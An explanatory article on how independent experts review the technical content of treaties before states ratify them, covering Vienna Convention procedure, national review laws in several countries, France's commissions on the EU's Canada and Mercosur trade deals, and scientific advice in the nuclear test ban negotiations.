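# Technical expert review of international agreements before ratification

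## What happens before a state is bound by a treaty?

In a technical expert review, specialists examine the factual and technical content of an international agreement before it binds the state. Many treaties depend on technical facts, such as how small a nuclear test a seismic network can detect or how fast a fish stock recovers. Their negotiators are mostly diplomats and lawyers under pressure to reach agreement, and can all accept a text that is technically wrong. Proposals for international limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raise the same problem. Few binding agreements on AI exist yet, so most experience with review comes from trade, arms control and the environment.

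Reviewers are independent if they did not negotiate the agreement and do not answer to those who did. How much they can achieve depends heavily on when a government consults them, because the law allows fewer changes as a treaty advances. The main rules are in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office officially published in Britain in 1980.

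### From mandate to agreed text

Suppose forty states want to stop factories from releasing a gas that damages the atmosphere. The gas and all the figures about it below are imaginary, but the steps are the usual ones.

Treaty negotiations begin with a mandate, a decision by an intergovernmental body such as the UN General Assembly to open talks on a stated subject. Getting a mandate can take years. *The Nexus between International Law and Science* (Orangias, 2022) follows the making of two treaties, the Paris Agreement on climate change and a treaty on marine life in the high seas that was still under negotiation at the time. For the high-seas treaty, the General Assembly set up a working group in 2004, the group settled its list of topics in 2011, and the Assembly convened the negotiating conference only in 2017.

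Experts whom governments consult before talks begin can influence almost everything about a treaty, including whether there is one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, reported in its second assessment that the evidence suggested a human influence on the climate. Orangias cites the secretariat of the UN climate convention as saying that this statement led many governments to intensify the talks that produced the Kyoto Protocol. In the example of the imaginary gas, the experts would say at this point how much damage the gas does and which factories release most of it.

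During negotiation every clause is still a draft, often with rival versions side by side. If a chemist points out that the proposed sensors miss small leaks, the delegates can change the sensors, the limit or the inspection rules that same week. But politicians tend to settle the hardest points last and in small groups. At Paris in December 2015, ministers led informal groups on the outstanding issues, and the conference president then finalized the draft with the ministers and the secretariat. The main expert report on the temperature goal dated from May. Scientists had much less opportunity to examine the changes made in the final days than the proposals that had been discussed for years.

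States then adopt the agreed text, by consent of all or, at an international conference, normally by a two-thirds vote. They also authenticate it, which makes the wording definitive under Article 10 of the Vienna Convention. Shortly before that, technical committees check the final text for accuracy and compare the translations, but this check need not cover the science.

After negotiators agree on a text, a government can still send it to experts before signing. At that point the government has promised nothing and can decline to sign, but it cannot correct the text alone. If experts find that a forty-state treaty sets the limit on a gas ten times too high, for example, the other thirty-nine states have to agree to reopen the text, and each may want to take back a concession it made.

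### From signature to entry into force

Signature usually closes the negotiation and shows that a state intends to join. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) calls the common form "simple signature". It imposes no positive duties under the treaty, and the state must take a later step to consent to be bound. However, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not become a party. For example, a signatory of the gas treaty probably could not triple its output in the meantime.

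Articles 12 and 13 allow states to agree that signature itself, or an exchange of documents such as letters, will bind them. The United Nations handbook describes binding signature as common in treaties between two states and rare in treaties among many. When states choose it, there is no later stage for consultation, so any review has to be complete before they sign.

The gap between signing a treaty and ratifying it ordinarily gives each state time to seek approval at home and pass any laws needed to carry out the treaty. Parliamentary scrutiny, in which elected members examine the treaty with or without a power to block it, generally takes place during this gap, as does the fourth opportunity for expert review. The handbook notes that there is generally no deadline for ratifying a treaty after signing it, so international law does not force a government to hurry its reviewers.

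Ratification is the formal act by which the state consents to be bound. The government normally has to deposit a signed document with whoever keeps the treaty, often the UN Secretary-General. A vote in parliament is not enough, even where people call it "ratification". A state that never signed can often join later by accession, which has the same effect as ratification but leaves no interval between signature and consent.

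If a government skips a review that its own law requires, the treaty will usually still bind the state. Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state invoke a breach of its internal rules on treaty-making to invalidate its consent only if the breach was manifest and the rule was of fundamental importance. National review laws therefore have to stop the minister from ratifying a treaty before the review is complete.

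Even then the treaty may not be in force. If the gas treaty requires thirty ratifications, the first state to ratify must wait for the thirtieth. If a treaty has no such rule and the states have not agreed on one, it takes effect only when all the negotiating states have consented.

### What a signatory can still change

After signing a treaty, a state usually chooses whether to accept it, refuse it or add a reservation. A reservation is a unilateral statement, made on signing or joining, that excludes or modifies the legal effect of certain provisions for that state. Article 19 of the Vienna Convention bars a reservation if the treaty forbids it, if the treaty permits only specified reservations that do not include it, or if it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Other states may object to a reservation, but in many cases a state that stays silent for twelve months is considered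 to have accepted it.

Reservations are poorly suited to fixing technical flaws in a treaty. They can only loosen or alter obligations between the reserving state and the other parties, and they do not change the treaty among those other parties. Suppose that reviewers conclude, after signature, that the monitoring network for the gas is too weak. Their government would want more sensors in the other thirty-nine countries, which a reservation cannot require. Reservations are better suited to cases where reviewers find a duty impractical for their own state. This option mostly disappears in a treaty between two states. A statement after signing that seeks to change the other side's terms is in substance a request to renegotiate, and the International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) notes that it is not a reservation.

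Late review can still persuade a government to delay ratification, pass stronger domestic rules than the treaty requires, or seek a supplementary agreement with the other states. But its influence comes mainly from the threat of refusal to ratify. If the fault lies in one annex of a useful treaty, refusal would mean rejecting the useful parts as well.

### Agreements that take effect sooner

States sometimes apply a treaty before ratifying it. Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, they may agree to provisional application, which means applying all or part of a treaty before it formally enters into force. The International Law Commission, a UN body that codifies and clarifies international law, gives urgency and building trust as reasons for doing so. The practice is common in some places; in a collection of 59 treaties from the Economic Community of West African States, all but 11 provided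 for it.

In the Commission's reading, provisional application normally creates a legally binding obligation, and a state that breaks it is responsible under international law. It is easier to leave than a treaty in force, because a state can normally end it by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party, though rights and duties that have already arisen survive. The Commission insists that provisional application is not a means of bypassing domestic procedures. Yet the trade and cooperation agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom is dated 30 December 2020, and the two sides applied it provisionally from 1 January 2021. Nobody can review a major trade agreement in two days, so an expert who started at signature would have been examining an arrangement that businesses were already using.

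Governments can also avoid treaties by making a non-binding understanding, a political commitment that creates no treaty duty and normally needs no ratification. The International Law Commission is now trying to define such documents. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026), by the chair of the Commission's drafting committee, presents a provisional text that defines them as written agreements between states or international organizations that "as such" create no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. The text also covers agreements by ministries, agencies and territorial units such as cities. Fife reports that some of these bodies conclude them without authorization from a higher authority.

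A non-binding agreement gives reviewers no interval between signature and ratification in which to work. A late review also matters less, because the participants can revise a political commitment without amending a treaty. The committee still treated such documents as legally relevant. Some members pointed out that a non-binding agreement may later help to interpret a binding treaty, so a careless technical definition can still have an effect after the agreement that contained it has lapsed.

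### What counts as technical content

The gas treaty bans any release above 10 tonnes a year, and its detection limit is the smallest release that its monitoring network can reliably detect. Suppose the network has a 30% chance each year of detecting a factory that releases 20 tonnes. If the years are independent, the chance that this factory escapes detection for five years is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%. Many people would consider that a tolerable deterrent, but the network also raises false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 factories cheat in this way, and each honest factory has a 2% chance a year of setting off an alarm, a typical year brings 3 correct alarms and about 20 false ones. About seven in eight accusations would then be against honest owners. A more sensitive setting would catch more cheats but also accuse more honest owners. Experts can calculate this trade-off, but deciding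 how sensitive the network should be is partly a political choice.

A numerical threshold also mixes fact and judgement. The parties to the Paris Agreement undertook to hold the rise in average global temperature well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Scientists can say which years make a sensible baseline, how to measure the average and how much more damage to expect at the higher figure, but they cannot determine scientifically how much damage is worth accepting to avoid a given cost. Two advisory bodies of the climate convention reviewed the temperature goal for two years and reported before the states adopted it.

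Other reviewers examine the same clauses for different reasons. A legal reviewer of the gas treaty asks whether "release" includes accidents and whether the text conflicts with older treaties. An impact assessor estimates the likely economic, social, health or environmental effects, such as how many factories would close. Members of parliament ask whether the treaty is worth joining. A technical reviewer asks whether the limit is measurable and whether the monitoring network would detect a violation. These tasks overlap, but none replaces the others, since even a legally flawless text can prohibit something that no instrument detects.

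### Five ways in which reviews differ

The term "expert review" covers processes that differ in who reviews, what question they answer, when they do it, whether they publish their findings, and whether anyone must act on the result. Two bodies that Orangias describes, both of which advised on the Paris Agreement, show how much these processes can differ within a single negotiation.

| Feature | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Climate convention's scientific advisory body |
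|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | Authors whom the panel neither pays nor employs; its 195 member states vote on approving reports | State representatives and experts whom states nominate |
| What question? | What research shows about climate change, its effects and possible responses | What the science means for the convention, plus questions from the parties' conference |
| When? | In multi-year cycles, with technical papers on request | Before and during drafting |
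| Do they publish? | Yes, for governments and the public | Written conclusions go to the conference; sessions are normally private |
| Must anyone act? | Negotiators may use the findings; none must adopt them | The drafting group had to take its work into account |

The panel's authors come closer to independence, as defined above, than the advisory body's members do, although governments still approve the panel's reports. The panel adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after an outside review of its procedures. Some parties proposed such a policy for the advisory body, but others opposed it.

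Neither body reviewed a finished treaty. Orangias finds that scientific bodies take part while states are drafting the text but generally not afterwards, when the process becomes more legal and political. The study covers only two environmental treaties and the bodies that the negotiating states formally involved, so it would not include a national academy that advises one parliament before ratification. Still, the finding suggests that the international process has no regular place for an independent review of the final wording, which leaves individual states to arrange one.

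### Delay, democratic control and irreversibility

People disagree about whether experts should review treaties before ratification. The easiest objection for governments to raise is delay, since factories go on releasing gas while experts examine the gas treaty. Supporters can answer that review need not add time, because the interval before ratification exists anyway and experts can work alongside negotiators, as they did on the Paris temperature goal.

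People also disagree about how expert review affects democratic control. Members of parliament who must accept or reject a treaty with a long technical annex may be unable to assess what they are voting on, and independent advice could help them make an informed decision. But it could also shift the decision to unelected experts, especially if they meet in private or present a political preference as a finding. Requiring ministers to respond to a published report would give experts much less power than allowing them to block ratification.

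The main reason to review a treaty before joining is that the decision is hard to reverse. Withdrawing from a treaty in force is generally harder than declining to join, and a state can't count on a technical mistake to release it. Article 48 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to invoke an error of fact that formed an essential basis of its consent, but not if the state contributed to the error or had reason to suspect it. A state whose minister ignored a warning from experts would have trouble invoking the article. But delay can also do irreversible harm, for example if gas emitted during the review stays in the atmosphere for a century.

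## Which governments already require expert review?

Several governments must by law examine a treaty before it binds them, but few of these requirements cover science or engineering. The most detailed requirements apply to trade agreements, and the usual reviewers are economists, lawyers and members of parliament. The main exception is an American law that requires a report on how the parties to an arms-control agreement can verify each other's compliance.

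### Economic reports on trade agreements

The United States requires independent economists to review trade agreements. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties*, the president must send the details of an agreement to the International Trade Commission, a federal agency that takes no part in the negotiations, at least 90 days before signing. The president must also keep the commission informed as the text changes. The commission must report to the president and Congress no later than 105 days after signing on the agreement's likely effects on national output, trade, jobs, consumers and particular industries. It must also review other economists' work on the agreement and explain where their conclusions differ from its own. The president must publish the report.

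The U.S. International Trade Commission (USITC) has at least 195 days to complete its report on a trade agreement, but it does not have to finish before the agreement is signed. When government funding lapsed, the commission extended its deadline by 35 days in *United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement*, a notice about the deal that replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement. The report was then due 140 days after the three countries signed.

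The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2022) describes substantive revisions to that agreement after its text first came out, and notes that Congress had also made administrations renegotiate parts of earlier trade agreements before it would consider them. So a signed text can still change if a legislature's approval is in doubt and the other governments want the deal. But the revisions to that agreement came mainly from bargaining between the administration and House Democrats, largely over labour rules, medicines and enforcement, rather than from the commission's estimates.

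This report is required only for agreements made under trade promotion authority, a law by which Congress promises a quick vote without amendments if the president meets its conditions. The latest version expired in July 2021, and LeClercq (2026), in *Democrats won Congress. Now they must win back trade policy*, still treated it as lapsed in November 2026. The rules on the commission's report remain in law, but they cannot apply to a new agreement until Congress renews the authority.

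US presidents have continued to make trade deals by other routes. No economic report was compulsory for a 2025 agreement with Cambodia, which the two governments negotiated within months. LeClercq, a former US trade official, criticizes it as a rushed deal with unrealistic commitments. Her article is an opinion piece in favour of more congressional control, and a compulsory report might not have improved the deal.

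The same law requires advisory committees to report earlier, within 30 days of the president's notice of intent to sign. The president must give that notice at least 90 days before signing, so the reports should arrive while the text can still be changed. However, the committee members represent particular sectors, so they often have a stake in the outcome.

The European Commission, which negotiates trade agreements for the European Union (EU), starts its main study earlier still. Since 1999 it has hired consultants to write sustainability impact assessments during the talks, estimating a deal's economic, social and environmental effects. The consultants publish their work and the Commission replies to it. The EU treaties do not require this practice. The consultants work for the institution that negotiates the deal, and the negotiators do not have to wait for their findings. The assessment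 of the agreement with Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, appeared after the two sides had announced a deal.

### Reports on whether arms control can be verified

The American law on verification dates from 1977. The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* requires the Secretary of State to report to Congress on how far the components of a concluded arms-control agreement can be verified. The State Department must assume that the other side could use any concealment method the agreement does not expressly prohibit, and could change its normal practices to obstruct checks. If this law covered the imaginary gas treaty, analysts could not assume that factories would keep releasing gas through the chimneys with sensors.

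A 1999 amendment made earlier review possible by letting the chair or senior minority member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee demand a report on a proposal the United States has made to another country or received from one. An opposition politician can therefore ask whether a clause is verifiable while negotiators can still rewrite it.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the reviewer is not independent of the negotiators. Until 1999, the duty fell on the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Congress then abolished the agency and gave the duty to the Secretary of State, whose department conducts negotiations. The agency had not been independent either, since the law had required its staff to take part throughout the talks.

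The law also requires the report only "on a timely basis", does not require its publication, and protects intelligence sources. An unfavourable report does not legally prevent ratification, though senators can use it as a reason to vote against a treaty.

### Scrutiny by parliaments

Australia sends almost every major treaty to Parliament's Joint Standing Committee on Treaties, together with a National Interest Analysis. It introduced this process in 1996 after complaints that governments had presented some treaties to Parliament after ratifying them. According to *Australia's treaty-making process*, a guide from the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, the committee begins its inquiry only after ministers have approved the final text and Australia has signed the treaty.

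The department responsible for the subject writes the analysis, which sets out the obligations, the costs, the consultations and the likely economic, environmental, social and cultural effects. Julia Morris, a former secretary of the Australian committee, said in evidence for the House of Lords International Agreements Committee's *Review of treaty scrutiny* (2025) that DFAT helps with the drafting and sometimes sends a weak draft back. That may improve the document, but both departments belong to the government that wants the treaty.

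DFAT's *National Interest Analysis [2018] ATNIA 1* (2018) covers an eleven-country Pacific trade agreement that Australia had signed on 8 March 2018. DFAT cited modelling by the Peterson Institute for International Economics, an American research institute, which put the gain to Australian income at 0.5% by 2030. The estimate came from outside the government, but DFAT chose which studies to cite and used them in a section on the reasons to join.

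The Joint Standing Committee on Treaties invites submissions from anyone with an interest and then advises Parliament on whether Australia should take binding action, according to its *Role of the Committee*. It generally reports within 15 or 20 days on which both houses sit, but these limits are informal and it can take longer. DFAT tells departments to allow four to six months. The government can exempt urgent or sensitive treaties, and Morris said that the government had sometimes taken binding action before an inquiry ended.

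How closely members examine a technical point can depend on who happens to notice it. Morris recalled a change to the list of endangered species that the committee's staff considered routine. The change would have stopped recreational fishers from catching a newly listed fish, and one member had many of these fishers in his area, so the committee investigated in detail. Scientists on staff might have noticed the issue without him, but the committee relies on members of parliament, a secretariat and the witnesses it calls.

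The committee is still active. Its *Media Releases* for October 2025 list a hearing on amendments to the International Health Regulations, the global rules on disease outbreaks, as part of an inquiry that had lapsed with the previous Parliament. According to AFTINET, an Australian group that campaigns on trade, the committee's majority recommended in 2021 that the government consider having an independent expert body do the modelling for trade agreements. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent research body, had already proposed that agreements be independently assessed before they are signed.

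In Britain, Part 2 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 does not require anyone to consult an expert before a treaty is ratified. It gives both Houses of Parliament 21 joint sitting days to consider most treaties that need ratification. If the House of Commons votes against ratification, the government must explain why it still wants to ratify and wait another 21 days, and the Commons can repeat the vote. If only the House of Lords votes against, the government must explain itself but does not have to wait. A minister can bypass the process in exceptional cases.

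Some lawmakers doubt that 21 days is enough to review a treaty. In a March 2026 debate, one peer called an in-depth, evidence-based review of a significant treaty in that time "frankly impossible" (Parallel Parliament, *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)*, 2026). The Lords committee had published a critical report the previous September, and its chair argued in *Treaty scrutiny* (Goldsmith, 2025) that Westminster lags behind other legislatures. In May 2026 the responsible minister wrote that officials would continue working on revised guidance (Chapman, 2026), but guidance would not change the 21 days set in the Act.

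In the UK, a political commitment already gives Parliament more time to examine trade agreements. The government published the UK–India agreement at signing but did not formally lay it before Parliament until 21 January 2026, as a speaker explained in a debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *UK-India*. The Lords committee could therefore hold an inquiry from September to January.

When the French constitution requires parliament to authorize a treaty's ratification, an organic law of 15 April 2009 obliges the government to attach an impact study to the bill. The study estimates the treaty's economic, financial, social and environmental consequences and analyses its effects on French law. Parliament usually receives it after the treaty is signed, and the law does not require the study's author to be independent of the government.

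### Specialist and legal advisers

Britain has one treaty reviewer with specialist scientific knowledge, the Trade and Agriculture Commission, which has a narrow remit. Under the Agriculture Act 2020, the government must report on whether a free trade agreement that affects farm products is consistent with maintaining British protections for health, animal welfare and the environment. Before reporting, it must ask the commission for advice on everything except human health. Ministers appoint the commission's members for their expertise, and the members do not negotiate agreements. The commission advised on the UK–Australia agreement in April 2022, four months after signature, and concluded that it did not require Britain to lower its protections. The commission's remit did not cover whether Australian imports would undercut British farmers.

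Article 42 of Regulation 2018/1725 requires the European Commission to consult the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent EU authority, on proposals and recommendations for international agreements that affect the protection of personal data. This includes recommendations to open negotiations, so the supervisor can comment on the mandate before any text exists. The supervisor normally has up to eight weeks to give its advice, which the Commission does not have to follow.

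In the Netherlands, Article 73 of the constitution requires the government to consult the Council of State on proposals for parliament to approve a treaty. The council, an independent body, examines whether legislation is lawful and workable. It generally reviews a treaty after signature and publishes its advice with the government's reply. Its members may question a weak factual justification, but they are not a panel of engineers or scientists.

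The Court of Justice of the European Union has the strongest power of legal review. Under Article 218(11) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a member state, the European Parliament, the Council or the Commission can ask the court whether a planned agreement is compatible with the EU treaties, as the Parliament did in 2026 for the Mercosur agreement. If the court finds it incompatible, the agreement cannot enter into force unless the parties amend it or the EU changes its treaties.

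The EU and Canada signed an agreement on sending airline passenger data to Canada in 2014, although the European Data Protection Supervisor had criticized the draft in 2013. The European Parliament then asked the EU's Court of Justice to review the agreement. In July 2017, the court ruled that the EU could not conclude it in that form, and the two sides had to negotiate a new one.

### The duties compared

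In the table, "independent" again means independent of the negotiators.

| Duty | Trigger | Reviewer | Independent? | Timing | Deadline | Published? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economic report | Agreement under trade promotion authority, now lapsed | International Trade Commission | Yes | Sees draft before signature; may report after | 105 days after signature | Yes | Advisory |
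| US verification report | Concluded arms-control agreement, or a proposal on request | Secretary of State | No | During or after negotiation | None fixed | Not required | Advisory |
| Australian National Interest Analysis | Major treaty | Responsible department | No | After signature | Accompanies the treaty to Parliament | Yes | Informs the committee |
| Australian committee inquiry | Major treaty | Members of both houses | Partly; government members can hold the majority | After signature | 15 or 20 joint sitting days, informal | Yes | Advisory |
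| UK 2010 Act | Most treaties that need ratification | Both Houses of Parliament | Partly; ministers sit in both | Usually after signature | 21 joint sitting days | Yes | Commons can block repeatedly |
| UK farm-trade advice | Free trade agreement affecting farm products | Trade and Agriculture Commission | Largely; ministers appoint members | After signature | None fixed | Yes | Advisory |
| Dutch advice | Proposal to approve a treaty | Council of State | Yes | Usually after signature | None fixed | Yes | Advisory; government replies |
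| French impact study | Bill authorizing ratification | Government | No | Usually after signature | Accompanies the bill | Yes | Informs parliament |
| EU sustainability assessment | Major trade negotiation, by practice | Consultants | Partly; the negotiating institution hires them | During negotiation | None binding | Yes | Advisory |
| EU data protection advice | Proposal affecting personal data | European Data Protection Supervisor | Yes | From the mandate onwards | Normally eight weeks | Yes | Advisory |
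| EU court opinion | Request by a member state or EU institution | Court of Justice | Yes | Before the EU is bound | None fixed | Yes | Adverse opinion blocks the agreement as it stands |

### France's two special commissions

France has twice asked outside experts to examine a trade agreement in addition to its impact study, though no law required it to. The European Commission had negotiated both agreements, and the French prime minister chose the reviewers, most of them academics, so they were independent of the negotiators.

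The first review concerned the EU–Canada trade agreement, known as CETA. The EU and Canada signed it in October 2016, and Emmanuel Macron promised an expert assessment during his 2017 presidential campaign. In July 2017 the French government appointed a commission under the economist Katheline Schubert to study the agreement's effects on the environment, the climate and health. The commission reported about two months later, in early September, only two weeks before most of the agreement began to apply provisionally.

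Schubert's commission expected CETA to have a slightly negative effect on the climate and criticized how little of the agreement dealt with the subject. It also found that the agreement opened duty-free quotas for roughly 65,000 tonnes of Canadian beef a year without settling what the animals could eat or how farmers could use antibiotics. The commission's main conclusions were mostly qualitative, and two months would have left little time for new economic and climate modelling.

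The government responded to the experts' criticism in October 2017 with an action plan. It promised to monitor imports, seek assurances that foreign investors could not use the agreement to attack climate measures, and press for stronger environmental terms in later EU trade deals. It did not ask to reopen CETA and went on to seek ratification. The National Assembly approved the agreement by 266 votes to 213 in July 2019, and the Senate rejected it by 211 to 44 in March 2024. CETA continued to apply provisionally, with its text unchanged.

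A second commission, under the environmental economist Stefan Ambec, examined the trade part of the EU–Mercosur agreement. The two blocs had announced a political agreement in June 2019 but had not signed it. The French government set up the commission the next month to examine sustainable development, including greenhouse gas emissions, deforestation and biodiversity. It received the commission's report in September 2020.

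Ambec's commission had time to estimate the draft agreement's effects. The draft gave Mercosur countries a low-tariff quota of 99,000 tonnes of beef a year, and producing more beef would require more pasture. The commission estimated that deforestation in the Mercosur countries could speed up by about 5% a year for six years. It also found that the cost of the additional greenhouse gas emissions would probably exceed the agreement's economic gains. Both results depend on uncertain assumptions, especially about how much new pasture would come from cleared forest and how much damage a tonne of carbon dioxide does. If ranchers mostly used existing land more intensively, there would be much less deforestation.

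The French government published the report and announced that it opposed the EU-Mercosur agreement as it stood. It demanded that the deal cause no additional deforestation, that the Mercosur countries respect their commitments under the Paris Agreement, and that imports meet European health and environmental standards. France still opposed the revised text that the two blocs concluded in December 2024, although it made staying in the Paris Agreement an essential condition and included new commitments on deforestation.

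Crediting Ambec's commission with those changes would be too generous, because other European governments, members of the European Parliament and environmental groups had made similar demands, and the French government wanted to please farmers. But the commission reported before signature to a government that was willing to withhold its support, while Schubert's reported after signature to one that wanted to proceed. Both differences probably mattered, but we cannot tell from two cases which mattered more.

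### What reviewers examine, and when

The American trade report is mostly about economics, as are large parts of the European, Australian and French studies. The Dutch council and the European court mainly examine law. The British advice on farm trade and the environmental parts of the EU assessments involve scientific questions, and the data protection supervisor needs to understand how computer systems handle personal information. Only the American verification report directly addresses the kind of engineering problem that can make an arms-control treaty fail, and the department that writes it also negotiates such treaties. None of these duties requires independent engineers or scientists to test, before a state signs a treaty, whether its limits and monitoring would work.

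Some of this advice can reach negotiators while they are still drafting. The EU's data protection advice does so by law, and its sustainability assessments usually do so by practice. The American verification report can also reach them in time if a senior member of Congress asks for it. Most of the other reviewers start after signature, when they depend on someone with the power to refuse the treaty. The European court has that power itself, and Congress had it over the agreement with Mexico and Canada. The Trade and Agriculture Commission lacks that power, so any serious fault it found after signature would remain in the text unless ministers or the House of Commons were prepared to hold up ratification.

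The International Trade Commission could report earlier with little change to the law. It already receives the details of an agreement 90 days before signature, and Congress could require a preliminary report within that period if it renewed trade promotion authority. The commission would work from an unfinished text and have to update its estimates later, but negotiators would see its main concerns before the president signed.

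## What did expert review change in the nuclear test ban debate?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would forbid every nuclear explosion, however small. Scientists have advised governments on such a ban since 1958. They have mainly studied whether one country can detect another's secret tests, and whether a country that stops testing can still trust its old weapons. Their work shaped the treaty's terms and its monitoring network, but did much less to persuade the United States Senate, which rejected the treaty in 1999.

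### The Geneva experts of 1958

Before governments began to negotiate a ban, scientists from both Cold War blocs met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to study how to police one. The western experts came from the United States, Britain, France and Canada, and the eastern ones from the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania. Their governments had chosen them, so they were not independent, but they studied only how to detect tests and did not consider whether a ban was a good idea.

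The experts at the conference agreed on a network of about 170 land stations and ten ships. They thought it would have a good chance of identifying underground explosions down to about five kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). Between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year would still look like explosions of that size, so inspectors would have to visit the sites. The day after the conference ended, President Eisenhower offered to negotiate, and talks opened on 31 October.

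The technical agreement soon broke down. American underground tests that October produced weaker seismic signals than the experts expected, so the network would confuse many more earthquakes with explosions. In 1959 Albert Latter and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that a state could muffle a test by firing it in a large cavity, a technique called decoupling. Soviet negotiators treated the 1958 findings as settled and suspected the Americans of looking for a way out. When scientists from both sides met again at the end of 1959, they could not agree on a common report. The joint study had started the talks, but its seismic estimates relied heavily on a single underground test and were hard to correct once governments had based their positions on them.

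The United States then proposed to permit underground explosions with a seismic magnitude below 4.75. Four decades later, Senator Jesse Helms cited that limit as an argument against a complete ban (Congressional Record, 8 October 1999). President Kennedy also sought a complete ban but could not get one, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2008 report *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. The treaty he secured in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where detection was easier, but still allowed underground tests.

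### A network designed before the treaty

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could share seismic data to watch for tests. Governments again appointed the members. The group kept working for twenty years, including long periods when nobody was negotiating a ban.

The Group of Scientific Experts ran three large trials. In the first, in 1984, stations in several dozen countries mostly exchanged short summaries of the signals they had recorded. The second, in 1991, made much more use of the recordings themselves. By the third, which began in January 1995, the main stations were sending continuous data to a single centre. Treaty negotiations had started a year earlier, so delegates could see a working prototype while they drafted the monitoring rules.

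They adopted much of the group's design. John Holum, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, described the result in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998). The treaty provides for 321 stations. Of these, 170 are seismic stations, which detect vibrations in the ground, and the rest detect sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air, or sample the air for radioactive material. Russia has 31 of the stations, China 11 and the Middle East 17, some in places the United States could not otherwise access.

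The nuclear test ban debate is the strongest historical example of experts influencing a treaty. They had time to find out what worked, and they finished while the text could still be changed.

### Why the treaty has no minimum yield

In 1995, negotiators still had to settle how large an explosion the treaty should allow. The nuclear powers wanted different exemptions, and President Clinton had at first considered a temporary treaty that permitted low-yield tests, as the Congressional Research Service recounts.

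That summer JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the US government on secret matters, studied what the country would gain from very small nuclear tests. The physicist Sidney Drell led the panel, which included veteran weapon designers from the laboratories. Much of its argument concerned boosting, in which the first stage of a modern warhead starts to fission and heats a little hydrogen gas until it fuses, releasing neutrons that greatly increase the fission. An explosion too small to start this process reveals little about whether the warhead would work, so the panel concluded that tests below that level had limited value for the United States. Tests of up to 500 tons could reveal more, but the panel thought the country could be confident in its existing weapons without them. It said policymakers would have to weigh any technical benefit against the harm to efforts to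 stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

The panel finished its summary in early August, and on 11 August 1995 Clinton announced that he would seek a ban with no permitted yield. The timing suggests that JASON's review contributed to his decision, but he had diplomatic reasons too. Senator Carl Levin recalled at the 1998 hearing that the United States had promised earlier in 1995 to complete a test ban as part of its case for extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A zero limit also ended the argument over whose exemption to adopt.

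A ban on nuclear explosions of any size cannot be fully verified, because no instrument can confirm that nobody anywhere has set off one equal to a few kilograms of TNT. Robinson (1999), in *Statement of C. Paul Robinson*, told senators that a strict zero limit was unverifiable. Robinson directed Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads. According to Ellis (1999), in *Stockpile Stewardship Tests Weapons By Computer, Not Explosions*, he wanted the limit set at what monitors could detect, because he feared that the United States would observe zero while others tested just below that level. But the parties would then have needed to keep renegotiating what was legal, because detection limits vary from place to place and improve over time.

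### From an explosion to a magnitude

An underground explosion crushes the rock around it and sends out a pulse of pressure. Seismometers thousands of kilometres away record how far the ground moves, and seismologists convert that movement into a magnitude. The scale is logarithmic, so one extra unit means ten times as much movement.

The relation between magnitude and yield depends on the rock. For the Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan, Frode Ringdal, the scientific secretary of the Group of Scientific Experts, and two colleagues published this formula in 1992:

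magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A one-kiloton test in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of 4.45. In the softer rock of the Nevada test site, the same explosion would register about 3.9. An analyst who applied a published Nevada formula (3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀ of the yield) to the Kazakh signal would estimate 4.5 kilotons instead of one. Some of the American accusations in the 1980s that the Soviet Union was breaking a 150-kiloton limit were based on errors of this kind.

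Decoupling means setting off a nuclear device in a large cavity to weaken its seismic signal. If the cavity is large enough, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the wall, and the pressure there is too low to crush the rock. The wall flexes and springs back, so much less energy escapes as seismic waves. The United States tried this in 1966, when it fired a 0.38-kiloton device in a cavity that an earlier test had left in a Mississippi salt dome. The ground moved about one-seventieth as much as it would have for a tightly packed explosion of the same size. That reduction lowers the magnitude by the logarithm of 70, or 1.85, so a fully decoupled one-kiloton test would register about magnitude 2.60.

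In 2002, a panel of the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, estimated that the treaty's network could detect explosions as small as about 100 tons across most of the northern hemisphere's land area, if they were packed tightly in hard rock. At Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site, the limit was as low as 10 tons, according to Physics Today's *NAS Finds No Flaws in Nuclear Treaty* (2002). The table converts these limits into magnitudes with the Kazakh formula.

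| Explosion | Magnitude |
|---|---|
| 1 kiloton, tightly packed | 4.45 |
| 100 tons, tightly packed: detection limit in most of the north | 3.70 |
| 10 tons, tightly packed: detection limit at Novaya Zemlya | 2.95 |
| 1 kiloton, fully decoupled | 2.60 |

The lower figures are rough because the formula comes from much larger explosions, but they show why decoupling has long worried verification experts. A one-kiloton test that is far above the detection limit when tightly packed could fall below it in a cavity.

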